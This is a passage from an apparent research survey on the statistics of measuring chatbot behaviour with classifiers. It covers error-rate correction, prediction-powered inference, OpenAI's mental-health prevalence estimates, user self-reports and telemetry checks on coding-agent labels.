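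Since measuring a classifier's error rates takes human labels, a team could skip the classifier and have people label a random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when human labels alone are better than a corrected classifier, given the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected classifier is better only for behaviours that occur in between 17% and 83% of conversations. If both are 99%, the range widens to between 1% and 99%. They tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

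For a behaviour at 0.1% neither plan works, because 500 random conversations would probably contain no case at all. It is more efficient to read a random sample of the flagged conversations and use a different formula:

prevalence = observed rate × precision / sensitivity

If people read 500 of the flagged conversations and confirm 41, the precision is 8.2% and the estimate is 0.099%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.13%. This interval is far narrower than the first formula could give for the same effort. The precision has to come from the same period as the observed rate, because precision falls when the behaviour becomes rarer. Sensitivity remains a weak point because the ten missed cases lie among almost 99,000 unflagged conversations, so researchers usually have to estimate sensitivity from conversations written for the purpose. If the classifier finds 45% of cases instead of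 90%, the true rate is double the estimate.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

These calculations apply directly to the figures OpenAI published in October 2025. Its estimates for psychosis and mania were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the 0.15% at 1.2 million people a week.

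OpenAI did not report sensitivity or specificity for these estimates, or say whether it had corrected them. At a rate of 0.01%, or one message in 10,000, a classifier with 99% specificity would produce about a hundred false positives for each true case, so OpenAI must have used a far more specific classifier, reviewed the flagged messages, or applied a correction. If 0.01% is the uncorrected share of messages flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.99%. Even at 99.995%, half of the flagged messages would be false positives.

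False alarms also accumulate across messages when a company counts users. Based on OpenAI's usage figures for summer 2025, the average weekly user sent about 26 messages a week. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per message could wrongly flag up to 0.026% of users each week, more than a third of the reported 0.07%.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods mature. In a footnote, it explains that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Because false positives raise the estimates and missed cases lower them, the true figures could be higher or lower than the published ones.

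Headcounts based on these shares are therefore rough, but even with large errors they indicate that many people are affected. If nine in ten of the users flagged for suicidal planning were flagged wrongly, about 120,000 people a week would remain. The headcounts are much less suited to detecting a rise or fall of a fifth from one year to the next.

### Unequal errors create differences

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations. Any such comparison depends on whether the measuring tool makes the same errors on both versions of the model.

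If a classifier has the same error rates in both groups, its errors only shrink the difference between them, as they did with the distress classifier. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This multiplier is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The distress classifier has a J of 0.625.

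Unequal errors are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two chatbots both flatter users in 1% of conversations, and the classifier finds 90% of the cases for each. Its specificity is 98% on the first chatbot and 99% on the second, perhaps because the first has a warmer style that the classifier sometimes mistakes for flattery. The observed rates are then 2.9% and 1.9%, so the second chatbot appears to flatter users a third less often, although both do so equally often. A correction that assumes 99% specificity for both would widen the gap, giving 2.1% for the first and 1.0% for the second.

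*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, and used a third model, Mistral Large, to judge which answers were correct. Based on the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
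|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher. Correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger, and the result still looked statistically reliable. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a wrong result that looked reliable, but the interval was too wide to use.

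The judge was unusually poor at this task, and better classifiers would cause less trouble. But comparing the judge's J between models can still miss the problem. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, J did not differ detectably between the two models, which were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a difference as a warning, without taking the lack of one as proof that the shared correction is safe.

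Independent evidence supports at least the direction of OpenAI's 65% reduction. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, depending on the topic. Their comparison used different conversations and a different baseline, so it can't confirm the size of the reduction.

### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

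Researchers often use labels in a statistical test, for instance to find out whether one group of users confides in chatbots more than another. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an LLM classifier's mistakes change the result of such a test.

The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left- or right-wing. 18 language models labelled the texts using several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran the same test twice for each hypothesis, once with human labels and once with a model's. They counted the model's result as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed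 none, missed a significant difference that the human labels showed, or reversed the direction of that difference.

The best models gave a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. For GPT-4o, the best overall, the details were as follows:

- It found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none.
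- It missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show.
- It reversed another 4%.

Assigning labels at random gave a wrong conclusion 53% of the time, so the smallest models were scarcely better than chance.

Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, a model scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure, but its labels still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement among human annotators didn't predict more reliable conclusions either. The total number of errors matters less than whether they occur more often in one group than in the other, which is what made the two identical chatbots look different. Results near the conventional significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

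By choosing among models and prompts, a researcher could usually get the answer they wanted. The team could produce a significant difference this way for 94% of the hypotheses where there was none, and for 70% when they used only the seven best models. They therefore advise researchers to fix their model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they tried.

The study probably overstates the risk with current models, since GPT-4o and its contemporaries are now old and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. It also judged results against significance tests on human labels, and a second set of human labels would sometimes have flipped the borderline results too. But it may understate the risk for a company that labels its own logs, because the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed and the company has to keep them.

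They also tested 21 ways of using a small number of human labels to correct the results. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones helped little, and the analysis still found a difference for 30–38% of the hypotheses where none existed. Two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, were much better at preventing these false positives. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label the texts that the model most likely mislabelled, reduced false positives to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels.

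However, the corrected tests missed more of the real differences, with the miss rate rising by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that increase comes simply from removing the bias, because a biased test finds many differences, real or not. But analysing 1,000 human labels alone, without the model's labels, gave the fewest wrong conclusions overall, about 20%. This advantage may not carry over to a log with millions of conversations, because some of the datasets were so small that the human labels covered up to 70% of them.

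### Correcting with a random human sample

Both repairs belong to a family of methods that avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model labels the whole log and people label a random sample of it. The sample shows how far the model's rate is off, and the analyst subtracts that error from the overall figure:

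estimate = model's rate in the whole log + (human rate in the sample − model's rate in the sample)

Suppose the model finds sycophancy in 12% of all conversations. In a random sample of 500, it finds sycophancy in 13%, and people find it in 9%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%. The correction works regardless of why the model overcounts, as long as the sample is random and comes from the same log.

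The uncertainty depends on how often the model and the people disagree. In this sample, the model flagged 30 conversations that people did not, and missed 10 that people flagged. The correction for each conversation is −1 in 30 cases, +1 in 10 and 0 in the other 460. These values have a variance of 40/500 − 0.04² = 0.0784, so the standard error is √(0.0784/500), or 1.25 percentage points. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 9% with a standard error of 1.28 points. The method removes the model's bias, but the model's labels for the entire log add only as much precision as about 20 extra human labels would.

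A more accurate model would help much more. If it made five overcalls and five undercalls, the standard error would fall to 0.63 points. People would have to label about 2,000 conversations to match that standard error.

A refinement called PPI++ gets more out of a mediocre model by trusting it only partly:

estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (model's rate in the whole log − model's rate in the sample)

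A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 8.5% with a standard error of 1.02 points. Matching that standard error with human labels alone would take about 790 of them. If the classifier is useless, the weight goes to zero and the analyst loses little compared with using only the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, though it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

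Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also introduced in 2023, extends the idea to questions such as whether sycophancy is more common in one country than another. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the shared principle as a corrected value for each conversation. If nobody read the conversation, the value is the model's prediction. If somebody did, it is:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being selected

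Suppose people read one conversation in 100, and one of the conversations they read has a prediction of 1 and a human label of 0. Its corrected value is 1 − 1/0.01 = −99. The value is so extreme because it also accounts for similar errors in the conversations nobody read, and the corrected values average out correctly. The analyst then uses them to compare countries.

The method also improves the predictions before using them, by training a small statistical model on the human labels. This model predicts how a person would label a conversation, given the LLM's label and facts such as the country. Each conversation's prediction comes from a version of the model that was not trained on that conversation's human label, so the model does not appear more accurate than it is.

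Each conversation's chance of being selected must be known and above zero, but it can vary between conversations. For example, a safety team could have people read half the flagged conversations and one in 1,000 of the rest. This uses the readers' time well, but a single missed case found among the unflagged conversations would count as 1,000 cases and make the estimate jump.

These methods need fresh human labels for each new log, unlike the formula based on sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the behaviour is more or less common in the labelled sample than in the log. Their method tolerates this difference as long as the classifier's error rates are the same in both. For a monthly metric, labelling a new random sample each month is safer, because the error rates may change with each new version of the chatbot.

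No correction of this kind can fix invalid human labels. If the people who read the 500 conversations mistake sympathy for sycophancy, more labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The problem is milder with experts, but OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health was desirable, so even a perfect correction would leave that uncertainty in the results.

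### Keeping the model's probabilities

Most labelling pipelines discard information about uncertainty before any correction begins, by recording each label as 1 or 0. A classifier could instead report a 30% chance that the tenant's email is about work, which would record the doubt about the bakery.

Wang and Li tested whether such probabilities are worth keeping. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category in three datasets: news sentences that might express an opinion, online comments that might be hate speech, and reports of protests. They ran every analysis twice, once with the probabilities and once with only the most likely category.

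Without any human labels, the probabilities gave more accurate results in five of nine comparisons. With human labels to correct them, they gave more accurate results in all nine. They reduced the typical error by 3–21% when the researchers corrected the model's output directly, and by 1–4% under design-based supervised learning.

A team using design-based supervised learning could reach the same accuracy with about 6–12% fewer human labels for the news sentences and 7–11% fewer for the protests. For hate speech, the saving ranged from nothing to about 6%. These savings are modest, but storing the few extra numbers needed takes almost no effort.

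The results for correction in the same experiments are more encouraging than those of Baumann and colleagues. With these newer models, design-based supervised learning was more accurate than the human labels alone in all nine comparisons, even without the probabilities. But for hate speech and protests, the simpler direct correction did worse than the human labels alone with every model when it used only the most likely category, much as the 500-conversation example would suggest.

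The probabilities seem to help because they partly track human disagreement. Five people labelled each news sentence. When a model labelled a sentence factual or opinion with higher probability, more of the five people had generally chosen the same label. There was no such pattern for sentences it labelled mixed. None of the datasets contains chatbot conversations, where much of the doubt comes from facts missing from the log, and a model's probabilities may not reflect that doubt accurately.

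### Turns in one conversation are not independent

The standard errors above assume that the labelled items are independent. That is reasonable for 500 conversations from 500 people, but not for 500 messages from 50 conversations, because a user who is distressed in one message is likely to be distressed in the next. In the extreme case, where all ten messages in each conversation share a label, the 500 messages contain no more information than 50. The standard error of a 9% rate would then be about 4 points instead of 1.28.

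Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined how much this matters for studies that correlate measurements of individual turns. He used 202 conversations (11,639 turns) with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A language model had labelled each turn for three features, including whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative. Schessl tested whether 66 measurements, such as how quickly the subject shifted, correlated with these labels.

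A conventional analysis that treated every turn as independent found 65 significant correlations among 113 tests. Schessl then applied two corrections. The first is a formula for the effective number of observations:

effective number = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here n is the number of turns, a is the correlation between a measurement's values in consecutive turns, and b is the same for the label. With 200 turns, a = 0.8 and b = 0.33, the effective number of turns is about 117. The p-value for a correlation of 0.15 then rises from 0.034 to 0.11, so the correlation no longer looks significant.

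The second correction resamples whole conversations. A computer draws 202 conversations at random from the original 202, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates the correlation. It repeats this 2,000 times. If the correlation often changes sign, the result depends on a few conversations and doesn't count as significant.

Only 35 of the 65 findings survived both corrections, and a stricter adjustment for the number of tests left 30. The formula alone would have kept all 65. Resampling removed more because it accounts for differences between whole conversations, which the formula ignores. One measurement had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across all turns, but only 0.024 when Schessl compared turns within the same conversation. It mostly distinguished some conversations from others and was little help in identifying which replies within a conversation were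 manipulative.

The 30 findings that failed may still be true, because the stricter test has less power to detect real links. The 46% failure rate is also specific to this collection. In three public collections of conversations between people, the same procedure removed none of 23 findings, none of 11 and one of 19. Each of those collections had at least a thousand conversations, and their labels did not tend to persist from one turn to the next. The labels in Schessl's data did persist, perhaps partly because the labelling model could see its previous five labels.

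Four German-speaking users supplied all 202 conversations, and one of them accounts for 79.1% of the turns. Resampling conversations wrongly treats two conversations by the same person as independent. Eight of the 35 surviving correlations changed sign when Schessl left out one of the users. He could not fix this by resampling users, because four people are too few to represent other users.

Companies with millions of users have no such shortage. Drawing one message from each conversation, as OpenAI's researchers did, removes the dependence between turns, but a heavy user can still contribute hundreds of conversations. Resampling users, with each person's conversations kept together, gives a confidence interval that accounts for dependence both between turns and between conversations from the same user.

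## Checks against users' own accounts and recorded actions

Correcting a classifier against a random sample labelled by people brings its results closer to what people would conclude from the same conversations, but those people also see only the transcript. If the tenant with the broken boiler left annoyed without saying so, a careful reader and a classifier could both count her as satisfied, and no correction would reveal the mistake. Finding it requires information from outside the transcript, either from the user or from a record of what the user and the software did.

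### Whether a conversation contains the answer

In *Measure only what is measurable*, a paper about customer-service chatbots, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025) question researchers' usual assumption that a transcript holds enough information to predict the user's rating. Some of these chatbots work mainly through buttons and yes-or-no questions, so their logs contain almost nothing about how the customer felt.

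They propose "conversation requirements" for metrics, like the system requirements for software. Researchers would use a metric only on conversations that were rich enough for it. Richness would depend on factors such as whether users type or click and how long the conversation lasts. Many logs contain enough to judge whether a chatbot writes fluently, but judging the user's mood may require much more information. When a log doesn't contain enough, they recommend a questionnaire.

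The paper presents no new data and sets no thresholds. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also think a full conversation reveals whether the task succeeded. This is plausible for a chatbot that changes a customer's booking itself, but doubtful for open-ended chat, where people often finish the task elsewhere and where Hicke and Tomlinson reached a kappa of only 0.25 on task completion.

Designers could also have the chatbot apologise or say a friendly goodbye, which may prompt customers to reveal what they think of the chatbot. This would give a classifier more text to work with, but polite people write "no problem" even when they have had a problem.

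### What users think while they chat

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people for their thoughts during the conversation. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 models, without knowing which. While chatting, they wrote notes that the model couldn't see, giving either their reason for sending a message or their reaction to the model's reply. The team collected 10,174 notes from 2,155 conversations.

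In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. According to the notes, the user is an anxious, inexperienced traveller who finds the model's checklist generic because it leaves out the conference they are attending. Their next message asks only for a structured breakdown, without complaining about the checklist.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 infer the notes from the conversations. For reactions, they also gave the models the user's next message if there was one. Another language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 on how close it was in meaning to the real note, where 2 meant minimal overlap and 3 meant partial overlap. The average score was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

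These scores can't be converted directly into an error rate for satisfaction labels. A model that correctly guessed the traveller was disappointed, but not why, would probably score poorly. The study also didn't compare the models with human guessers, so other people might have done no better.

In the same conversations, the team also found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes but 450 in the users' messages, so even a perfect reader of the messages would have found at most 45% of the cases in the notes. Language models did the sorting, so the counts are approximate, but the gap is large.

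Continuing a conversation is also an unreliable sign of satisfaction, because participants mostly went on to extend the same task whatever their reaction to a reply. The share of reactions that were clearly positive rose from 67% early in conversations to 79% later. Jin and colleagues think this is because the replies became more acceptable, but some of the rise may have come from unhappy participants dropping out, since they could start a new conversation at any time.

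Taking notes may have changed the conversations, since people who know they must record a reaction may form a stronger one. The notes also capture only thoughts that people were aware of. But in one respect the study probably understates the problem for ordinary logs. Its typical conversation had eight messages, counting both sides, while the typical WildChat conversation has two, so the user sends no message after the chatbot's reply that could show a reaction.

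### Labels from the person who wrote the message

Free-text notes are hard to compare with a classifier's fixed categories. In *Authors Should Annotate*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions instead. Users of echo, a free chatbot that recommends products, earned $0.08 for each answer to a pop-up question about their feelings or motives in the current conversation. The team selected 1,962 answers from 327 users and had outsiders guess them from the conversations. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

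| Who guessed | Match with the user's answer | Kappa within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 33% | 0.07 |
| Experts, on 300 of the questions | about 42–43% | 0.12 |
| Three language models | about 42–43% | 0.36 |

The models agreed with each other far more than the experts did, but were no closer to users' own answers. Even when all three models chose the same option, it matched the user's answer only 50.5% of the time. When the experts were unanimous, their choice matched 63% of the time, though this is based on just 46 questions (95% interval roughly 49% to 77%). In an ordinary agreement study, researchers would treat unanimous labels as the most trustworthy.

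The test was hard, partly by design, because the company's system generally aimed to ask about things the conversation had not already answered. One user who typed "How to make a blanket?" had to choose between motives such as relaxing and making a gift, and nobody could tell which from the message. Some of the options, which a language model wrote, also overlapped. A person worried that coffee dye would leave a smell in their hair could reasonably pick either "A bit annoyed" or "Wanting to avoid it". Outsiders would surely do better at recognising a request to rewrite an email. The three models tested were fairly small, and a stronger one might pick up more cues, but it couldn't identify a motive that left no trace in the conversation.

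Ma and colleagues also tested whether the users' answers were consistent enough to serve as a standard. They gave a model five questions that a user had answered and had it predict the user's answer to a sixth. Depending on the model, accuracy was 43–47% when the five questions came with the user's own answers, and 40–43% when they came with labels from language models instead. The user's own answers may have improved accuracy because the user's feelings were stable, but a habit of always choosing the mildest option would have the same effect.

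Payment also introduced errors, because some users sent messages just to trigger paid questions. The researchers removed those they caught. Three of the six authors work for the company behind the chatbot, and that company offers its labelling service to other researchers. Still, the basic finding that outsiders often misjudge a writer's feelings doesn't depend on whether the company's product is good.

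Researchers can also compare labels with users' answers to a questionnaire about their wider relationship with a chatbot. In a study of emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI found that a small group of heavy voice users often had emotionally expressive conversations. In a survey, they were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. This supports using the label to compare groups of users, but it doesn't show that any particular conversation was labelled correctly.

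### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Asking users constantly would be intrusive, so researchers often look for a reaction in the user's next message. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier given only the conversation and the chatbot's reply had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 75%. Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95%.

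That dataset was unusually informative because people had to write feedback when a reply was bad. Users of a deployed chatbot didn't have to, and users often don't explain what went wrong unless they are required to. On conversations from that chatbot, adding the next message improved a related score only from 65 to 71. The classifier had no training on those conversations, which may also account for some of the difference.

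The ChatGPT usage study applies this method on a large scale. Chatterji and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's following message and label the interaction Good, Bad or Unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio was above seven for conversations about self-expression but only 1.7 for those involving images and other media. OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether "make the sky darker" counts as a complaint about a picture or as a new request.

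A ratio of Good to Bad leaves out everyone in the Unknown category. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a reply, and 700 are pleased and 300 are not. If a fifth of each group shows it in the next message, the log contains 140 Good and 60 Bad interactions, a ratio of 2.3, which matches the ratio among all 1,000 people. If unhappy users then become more likely to close the window, and only a tenth of them complain, the log contains 140 Good and 30 Bad. The ratio doubles to 4.7, although the same number of people are pleased. The rise in ChatGPT's ratio may well reflect better models, but a change in users' willingness to complain could also have contributed.

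Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings offer a partial check because they come directly from users. Chatterji and colleagues compared their label with these ratings and report that Asking messages, in which the user wants information or advice, score better on both. This is some evidence that the classifier can rank broad kinds of use, which is useful because human readers barely agreed with each other on the label. But few users press the buttons, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A person who leaves without comment usually gives neither a thumbs rating nor a next message, so both measures can be wrong about silent users even when they agree.

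Even when a user sends another message, its label depends on the rules for interpreting it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives annotators rules for judging whether programmers are satisfied with an AI assistant. If a programmer pastes in a new error message without comment, the label is "Cannot Judge", unless the assistant's last suggestion directly caused the error, in which case it is "Unsatisfied". The annotator therefore has to work out what caused the error.

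Another rule treats an apology from the assistant as a sign that the user was dissatisfied. This is risky because, although assistants often apologise after complaints, some apologise more readily than others. If an update made the assistant apologise less, measured satisfaction would rise even if programmers were just as frustrated.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this kind of feedback in WildChat and a second public log. They consider it useful for understanding users but a noisy signal for training models.

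### Failures that nobody mentions

Potts and Sudhof tried to find the failures that satisfaction labels miss. They found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failed conversations, partly because many conversations were short. In 63% of their sample, the user sent only one message. Users normally need a second message to complain about a reply, so nearly any failure in those conversations will show no overt sign. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%. That is close to the proportion of dissatisfaction that users left out of their messages in *ThoughtTrace*, although *ThoughtTrace* counts reactions rather than conversations.

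In the method's first stage, three language models check each conversation for 63 signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the model acknowledging a correction. In the second, a model reads a short report of those signals, but not the conversation itself, and decides whether there was a failure and whether it was visible. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the final labels.

The researchers chose this method because it produced much higher agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.84 on failures when they worked from the report, compared with 0.62 when they read the conversations directly. But both models read the same report, so if it wrongly listed a signal, both would probably make the same mistake and kappa would stay high. The 0.62 figure is a better guide to how far the models agree when each interprets the conversations itself.

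Potts and Sudhof read transcripts themselves while developing the categories and supervised the models' work. They did not compare the final labels with users' opinions, and they could not ask the users because the public dataset was anonymous. This matters most for "the walkaway", the most common type of invisible failure, in which the conversation ends abruptly. People may leave because the chatbot failed, as the researchers suggest, but they also leave once they have what they need.

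Asking users would not reveal every failure, however. In another type of failure, "the confidence trap", the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. If the chatbot confirmed the tenant's false belief that her landlord had 24 hours to fix the boiler, she would probably leave pleased and give it a thumbs up. Only someone who checked the law would discover the mistake. A satisfaction label can therefore record the user's feelings accurately even when the chatbot failed.

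Because WildChat's replies came from old models, Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 41.7% of the original replies as failures, but fewer than 10% of the new ones. Some of the new replies were its own, though a drop this large probably reflects real progress. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, which is almost inevitable when the user sends no second message.

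The 41.7% failure rate is hard to reconcile with the main result. Single-message conversations made up 63% of the full sample, and the overall failure rate was also 63%. If single-message conversations failed 41.7% of the time, about 98% of the longer ones must have failed. Either the smaller sample was unusual or the labels were less stable than the agreement figures suggest. *ThoughtTrace* supports the finding that users often keep quiet about problems, but people still need to check the overall failure rate by reading the conversations.

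### Comparing labels with recorded actions

When a model edits files or runs programs, software can record what happened without relying on anyone's interpretation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses such records to check labels for about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude read each session and assigned it to one of nine kinds of work, such as fixing something broken or planning a change. The researchers then compared the labels with telemetry, the data the software logs automatically, including whether lines of code were added or deleted. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

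Few chatbot labels have an external check like this one. The 90% figure is a kind of precision, so it doesn't show how many sessions that changed code received some other label. It also needs to be compared with the share of all sessions that changed code. If that share were 80%, random labels would have scored about 80%. And the check can't distinguish between building something new and fixing something broken, because both change code.

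It is harder to establish whether the work succeeded. Anthropic used two measures, both based on the transcript. For "judged success", Claude decided whether the user had accomplished what they set out to do. "Verified success" also required at least one concrete sign, such as a passing test, saved code that matched the task, or explicit confirmation from the user. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, Claude judged 77% of sessions to be at least a partial success, but only 15% were verified successes. For users rated intermediate or above, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%.

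Verified success is more trustworthy, but it depends on what people choose to do and write. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupational group. Anthropic suggests that they may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. Someone who tests the program after closing the session leaves no sign of success, and a passing test is weak evidence if the test was too easy.

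Claude also rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly based on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly might make the user look more expert, which would strengthen the measured link between expertise and success. Telemetry about code changes can't rule this out. Rating expertise from the opening instructions alone, before either the user or Claude has made any mistakes, would help test this.

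Logs give even less direct evidence of time saved. METR's study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot concerned how much time Claude Code saves programmers, which depends on how long the same work would have taken without it. Researchers can test a model's time estimates on tasks that people have already been timed completing. If the estimates are always twice the true time, halving them corrects the error, but if the model overestimates simple repairs and underestimates large projects, the error will depend on the mix of work. Even a good result would apply mainly to tasks like the timed ones, which had to be clearly defined in advance, whereas users of a coding agent often change their minds about what they want halfway through.

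### Choosing what to check against

The best check depends on the metric. Users are the best source on whether they felt satisfied, though their answers vary with how and when they are asked. They are a poor source on whether legal advice was correct. Telemetry can show that a program ran, but most conversations about landlords, illnesses or relationships leave no comparable record. Researchers therefore have much better external evidence about coding than about the emotional uses that worry many of them.

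To measure satisfaction, a company could ask a random sample of users one short question and use their answers as the human labels in prediction-powered inference. This should be better than relying on thumbs ratings, which come only from users who choose to give them.

The main difficulty is that people can decline to answer. In the echo project, users completed 84.3% of the surveys they saw, but they were paid and the pop-up appeared while they were still chatting. An unhappy user who has already closed the window won't see a pop-up. The company would have to contact some of the users who left, compare their answers with everyone else's, and publish the response rate with the result.

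Follow-up would help with coding too. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell whether people use the code from a session or throw it away. With users' permission, a company could check a sample of projects a month later to see how much of the code remained. The check would work best on sessions where the user was adding to an existing program, because some good code, such as a script for a single calculation, is only needed briefly.

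## Inferring the setting and purpose of a conversation

Some labels, unlike satisfaction labels, depend on facts outside the conversation that the user may never mention, such as whether they were at work, what they wanted the text for, and which product they were typing into. Analysts infer these facts in four main ways: they use the text alone, add the user's other conversations, add data stored alongside the text, or ask the organisation that runs the chatbot.

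### What "context" includes

Researchers use the word "context" loosely. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, divide it into three parts:

- The conversation history is every message up to the point in question.
- The person is the user, with their beliefs, preferences and habits of conversation.
- The wider situation is the environment or institution in which the conversation takes place. Fresh and Shin suggest that the same exchange would mean different things in a dive bar and on a Swiss mountaintop in a snowstorm.

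Their paper is about experiments, in which participants often all use the same interface in the same setting, so researchers can treat the wider situation as fixed. Logs contain conversations from offices, bedrooms and classrooms, and rarely record where each one took place.

Fresh and Shin treat the chatbot's system prompt as part of the "policy" that determines its replies, separate from the wider situation. Counting the prompt as part of the situation is simpler for labelling logs, since the operator chooses both the prompt and the product.

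The parts also affect one another. Fresh and Shin imagine an experimenter who gives a therapist and an internet troll the same rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms it down, while the troll insults it and the exchange gets worse. The transcripts differ because of the users, so a reader can't reliably infer the chatbot's instructions from the tone of one conversation.

Suppose a user pastes in a short message asking Dr Novak to move Thursday's meeting and writes "make this email more polite". Any one of the following facts would establish the purpose of the conversation, but the request includes none of them.

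| Part of context | Fact | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| History | The user had just asked for exercises in formal English | Language practice |
| History | The user had just drafted a sales pitch to Dr Novak's clinic | Work |
| Person | The user is a student and Dr Novak supervises her thesis | Coursework |
| Person | The user is Dr Novak's patient | Personal |
| Wider situation | The chatbot is part of a hospital's scheduling software | Work |
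| Wider situation | A researcher is paying the user to try out a chatbot | Test |

Some labels can be assigned without this information. The message counts as Doing in all six rows because the user wants the model to produce something, and its topic is writing in nearly all of them. But whether it counts as work changes from row to row, so a classifier given only the email will mislabel some rows because it gives the same answer for all of them.

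### Labelling from the text alone

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT relied on labelling messages from their text. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by topic, by whether they were work-related, and as Asking, Doing or Expressing. They also matched the messages to 332 work activities from O*NET, a survey of job characteristics that the US Department of Labor supports.

The classifier received up to ten earlier messages but no later ones, so it could use an earlier remark about a sales pitch but not a later "thanks, my boss will prefer that". In their four-country study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead assigned each conversation a topic based on its first five turns, so a conversation that began with recipes and reached the email in turn eight would count as cooking.

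OpenAI's classifier could answer "Ambiguous" when matching messages to work activities, but the prompt for judging whether a message is work-related has no such option. Adding an "unclear" category would show how much of the published share of work-related messages depends on guesses.

The main results were:

- Work messages rose from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a year later, but other messages grew faster, so work's share fell from 47% to 27%. Most of the fall came from existing users changing their habits, rather than from new users who worked less with ChatGPT.
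- About 49% of messages were Asking and 40% were Doing. Among work messages, 56% were Doing, and nearly three quarters of those involved writing.
- Two broad groups of activities covered about 81% of work messages. One was obtaining, recording and interpreting information. The other combined making decisions, giving advice, solving problems and thinking creatively.

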